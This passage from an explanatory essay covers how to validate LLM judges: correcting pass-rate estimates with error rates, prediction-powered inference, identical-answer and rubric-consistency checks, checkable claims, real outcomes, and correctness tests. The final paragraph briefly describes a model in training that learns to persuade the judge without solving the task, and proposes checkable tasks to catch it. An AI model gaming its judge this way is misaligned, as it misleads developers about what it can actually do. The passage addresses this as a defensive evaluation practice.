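| No correction | – | – | 60% |
| From expert labels on letters | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| From a mathematics test | 95% | 95% | 61% |

Correcting the estimate with the borrowed rates makes it slightly worse than leaving it uncorrected, because the borrowed rate for accepting bad letters is 5% and the judge's real rate is 30%.

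The correction works when only the share of good answers changes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* tested this by varying the share of good answers among the labelled cases from 30% to 70%, while about 51% of the test answers were good. The correction's average error stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while the paper's own method was off by 14 points at both 30% and 70%.

However, a judge's error rates can differ greatly even between exam subjects. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured them with an index equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A judge that passes good and bad answers equally often scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 in mathematics and 0.18 in biology when marking answers from the smaller Gemma 3 12B. The correction formula divides by this index, so a low value magnifies any mistake in the estimated error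 rates.

Comparing two models is harder still, because a judge's error rates can depend on whose answers it marks. In biology, the same judge scored 0.53 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.18 on Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but it came out 11.5 points behind on the judge's raw verdicts. After correcting both models with one shared set of error rates, it came out 21.8 points behind, with a confidence interval well below zero. If error rates don't carry over from mathematics to biology, or from one model's answers to another's, a developer has no good reason to expect them to carry over from mathematics to advice.

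Even with the right rates, the correction may not save many labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that passes 30% of outputs, a confidence interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 labels, however many verdicts the judge gives. Their formulas also imply that a judge equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right at least 85% of the time before the corrected estimate can be more precise than averaging the same number of human labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The judges of medical replies in the expert checks, at 70% to 80%, would probably fall short too.

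A related method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the average of the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust that average. In the version Fiedler tested, the adjustment shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse. In biology, with separate labels for each model, the method put Gemma 3 ahead of Qwen, but by 13.7 points instead of 4.8.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of bad outputs and the judge's error rates together, using a small set of outputs with human labels and a much larger set with only the judge's verdicts. The human labels also set a range for each error rate, which prevents implausible estimates when labels are few. A stratified version divides the outputs into groups by the judge's confidence, makes a separate estimate for each group and averages the results, weighted by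 group size.

On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the basic version lowered the mean squared error (the average of the squared mistakes) by up to about 9%, and the stratified version by up to about 30%, compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction has the same effect as adding roughly 40% more labels. That is a useful saving, but the method still needs labels.

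Shen and colleagues also prove that if the assumed error rates are wrong, the estimate stays biased however much data is collected. More data reduces only the random error, so a developer would become more and more certain of a false figure. If 5% of outputs are bad, a mistake in the rate at which the judge rejects good outputs biases the estimate 19 times as much as an equal mistake in the rate at which it catches bad ones.

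A developer could group outputs by task instead of confidence, with separate rates for letters, reports and programs. This would account for changes in the mix of tasks and differences in the judge's skill across them, but only for tasks with expert labels. The correction also relies on the experts' definition of "better". It changes only the average, so the individual verdicts used in best-of-N selection and training would be wrong as often as before.

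### Checks that need no correct answer

Some faults in a judge can be found without labels. For example, a judge that compares two identical answers should call a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls a preference between identical answers "dark current", after the signal a light sensor gives in complete darkness.

The researchers tested two judges on 102 items from RewardBench 2, each with a neutral and a stricter set of instructions. When the two answers were identical, none of the four combinations produced a false preference. But when the judges had to pick the better of two different answers, both combinations with strict instructions missed the researchers' threshold for usefulness, one of them narrowly. With the stricter instructions, Qwen2.5-32B's correct choices fell from 168 to 120 out of 204, mainly because it called 67 ties instead of one.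 A judge that always called a tie would pass the test with identical answers but could never pick the better of two different ones.

Developers should also check the results of both tests for each kind of task, because a judge can pass on average but do badly on one kind. In a larger study of 485 other items, another judge passed on average. But when given strict instructions, it chose the labelled answer in only 58 of the 154 comparisons (38%) that tested whether answers followed precise instructions.

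Two identical answers are also an easy case. A harder test, closer to what a judge sees in use, would compare two differently worded answers of equal quality. Usami and colleagues left out such text pairs because nobody had independently established that the answers were equally good. They could run this test only on code, where a program confirmed that two different functions gave the same results on every permitted input. All three judges called a tie on all 96 pairs. The harder test therefore needs labels, which they had only for checkable work.

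Another check is whether a judge follows its own rubric. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four judges score answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. They fitted a formula that predicts the verdict $o_i$ from the scores $f_{ij}$:

$$o_i=\beta_0+\sum_{j}\beta_j f_{ij}+\varepsilon_i$$

The weights $\beta_j$ show how much each criterion counts toward the verdict, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict that the scores don't explain. The unexplained share of the variation in verdicts was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and as much as 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it did not reason first. Letting the criteria interact in the formula explained only a few percentage points more. Scores on most criteria were also highly correlated with each other, often above 0.93, so the five scores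 together carried little more information than a single score.

Some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate. The instructions told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject, so a judge could reasonably give safety more weight in a medical question than in a coding question. A formula with one set of weights for all questions would count this as a failure to follow the rubric. The high correlations may also partly reflect real differences in quality, because a better model often writes answers that are both more correct and more complete. The judges are also several generations old. Feuer and colleagues make a good case for running the check, but their percentages are a weak guide to current judges.

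Failing either check is a good reason to reject a judge or change its instructions. A judge that prefers one of two identical answers will add noise to close comparisons, and if its verdict is only weakly related to its rubric scores, the developer can't claim that it measures what the rubric describes. But a judge can pass both checks and still be wrong. One that adds up its criterion scores to get the overall mark will always pass the rubric check, even if those scores are as far off as GPT-4o's were in the Polish examination.

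These checks can use a developer's real prompts, so they cover the right mix of tasks. They can detect some failures in the judge's skill, as the minimal edits to scientific sentences did, but they don't test whether the judge and the user mean the same thing by "better".

### Checkable claims and later outcomes

Another way to validate a judge is to divide a long answer into claims and check the ones that can be verified. For example, a letter to a tenant might cite a statute, state a deadline and advise against withholding rent. Someone can look up the statute and the deadline, then test whether the judge spots mistakes in them. This measures how well the judge catches factual errors in open-ended work, which is one part of the skill it needs.

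Accuracy on single claims doesn't guarantee an accurate verdict on the whole report. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of true claims, its errors are independent, and it rejects a report if it flags any claim. It would reject 64% of reports whose 20 claims are all true ($1-0.95^{20}$). In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), each final label combined several judge decisions, so the researchers validated the final labels against ratings from four people and two language models, and reported the judge's agreement with each group separately.

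Dividing an answer into claims can bring back the selection bias on a smaller scale. The test includes the statute and the deadline because someone can check them, but it leaves out the advice about rent, which may matter most to the tenant. A developer can estimate how much this matters by asking experts to compare 100 pairs of letters and note what decided each choice. If a checkable claim decided 30 of the choices, the judge's accuracy on claims is relevant to about 30% of its verdicts, and the other 70% still need expert labels.

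Some work can eventually be checked against real outcomes, such as whether a forecast came true, an experiment succeeded, or an appeal was won. A developer can store the judge's verdicts and compare them with these outcomes months later. The outcomes don't depend on anyone's taste, and they may reflect what the user wanted better than an expert's opinion of the text does.

But this also tests the judge on a selected set of cases, since it leaves out work with no clear result, such as most essays, and work whose results take years. Verification bias can also return, because a laboratory that runs only the experiments the judge recommends never learns how many good ones the judge rejected. The laboratory can reduce this bias by running a few rejected experiments chosen at random, if it can afford to.

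Luck also makes outcomes noisy. A laboratory might try two research plans with independent results, one with a 60% chance of success and the other with a 50% chance. There is then a 30% chance that only the better plan succeeds and a 20% chance that only the worse one does. Even a judge that always picked the better plan would therefore match the outcome in just 60% of the cases where the results differ. Telling that judge from a coin toss would take roughly 100 such cases, or about 200 pairs of plans, and the developer may have replaced the judge before those results are in.

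Outcomes are most useful where they come quickly, come often and don't depend on the judge's choices, as with short-term forecasts. For advice and research, outcomes are better used as an occasional check on the experts, who may share the judge's mistaken idea of what works.

### Correctness tests as a minimum requirement

Developers have good reason to worry if a judge fails a test with correctness labels, even though passing would prove little about open-ended work. A judge that barely distinguishes right from wrong answers to biology questions, as in Fiedler's results, is a poor candidate for grading medical reports. A developer can find this out with an existing answer key before paying any doctors.

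Whether a judge must reach a minimum score on checkable tasks should depend on the work it will judge. A judge of poems may not need to be good at mathematics, and the small reward model that did best on WritingPreferenceBench might fail a hard exam. A minimum score makes sense for research reports, legal memos and medical advice, where a wrong fact can ruin an otherwise good answer. It is also better to use the score as a threshold than to rank judges by it, because the leading judges now score so close together on JudgeBench.

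Correctness labels are also useful during training. If a developer mixes some checkable tasks into the prompts, a model that learns to persuade the judge without solving the task will get high scores from the judge and low ones from the answer key. This catches only deception that extends to the checkable tasks. But the developer can reuse the key with almost no extra effort after every change to the judge or its instructions, whereas a new set of 200 expert labels would take another 40 hours.
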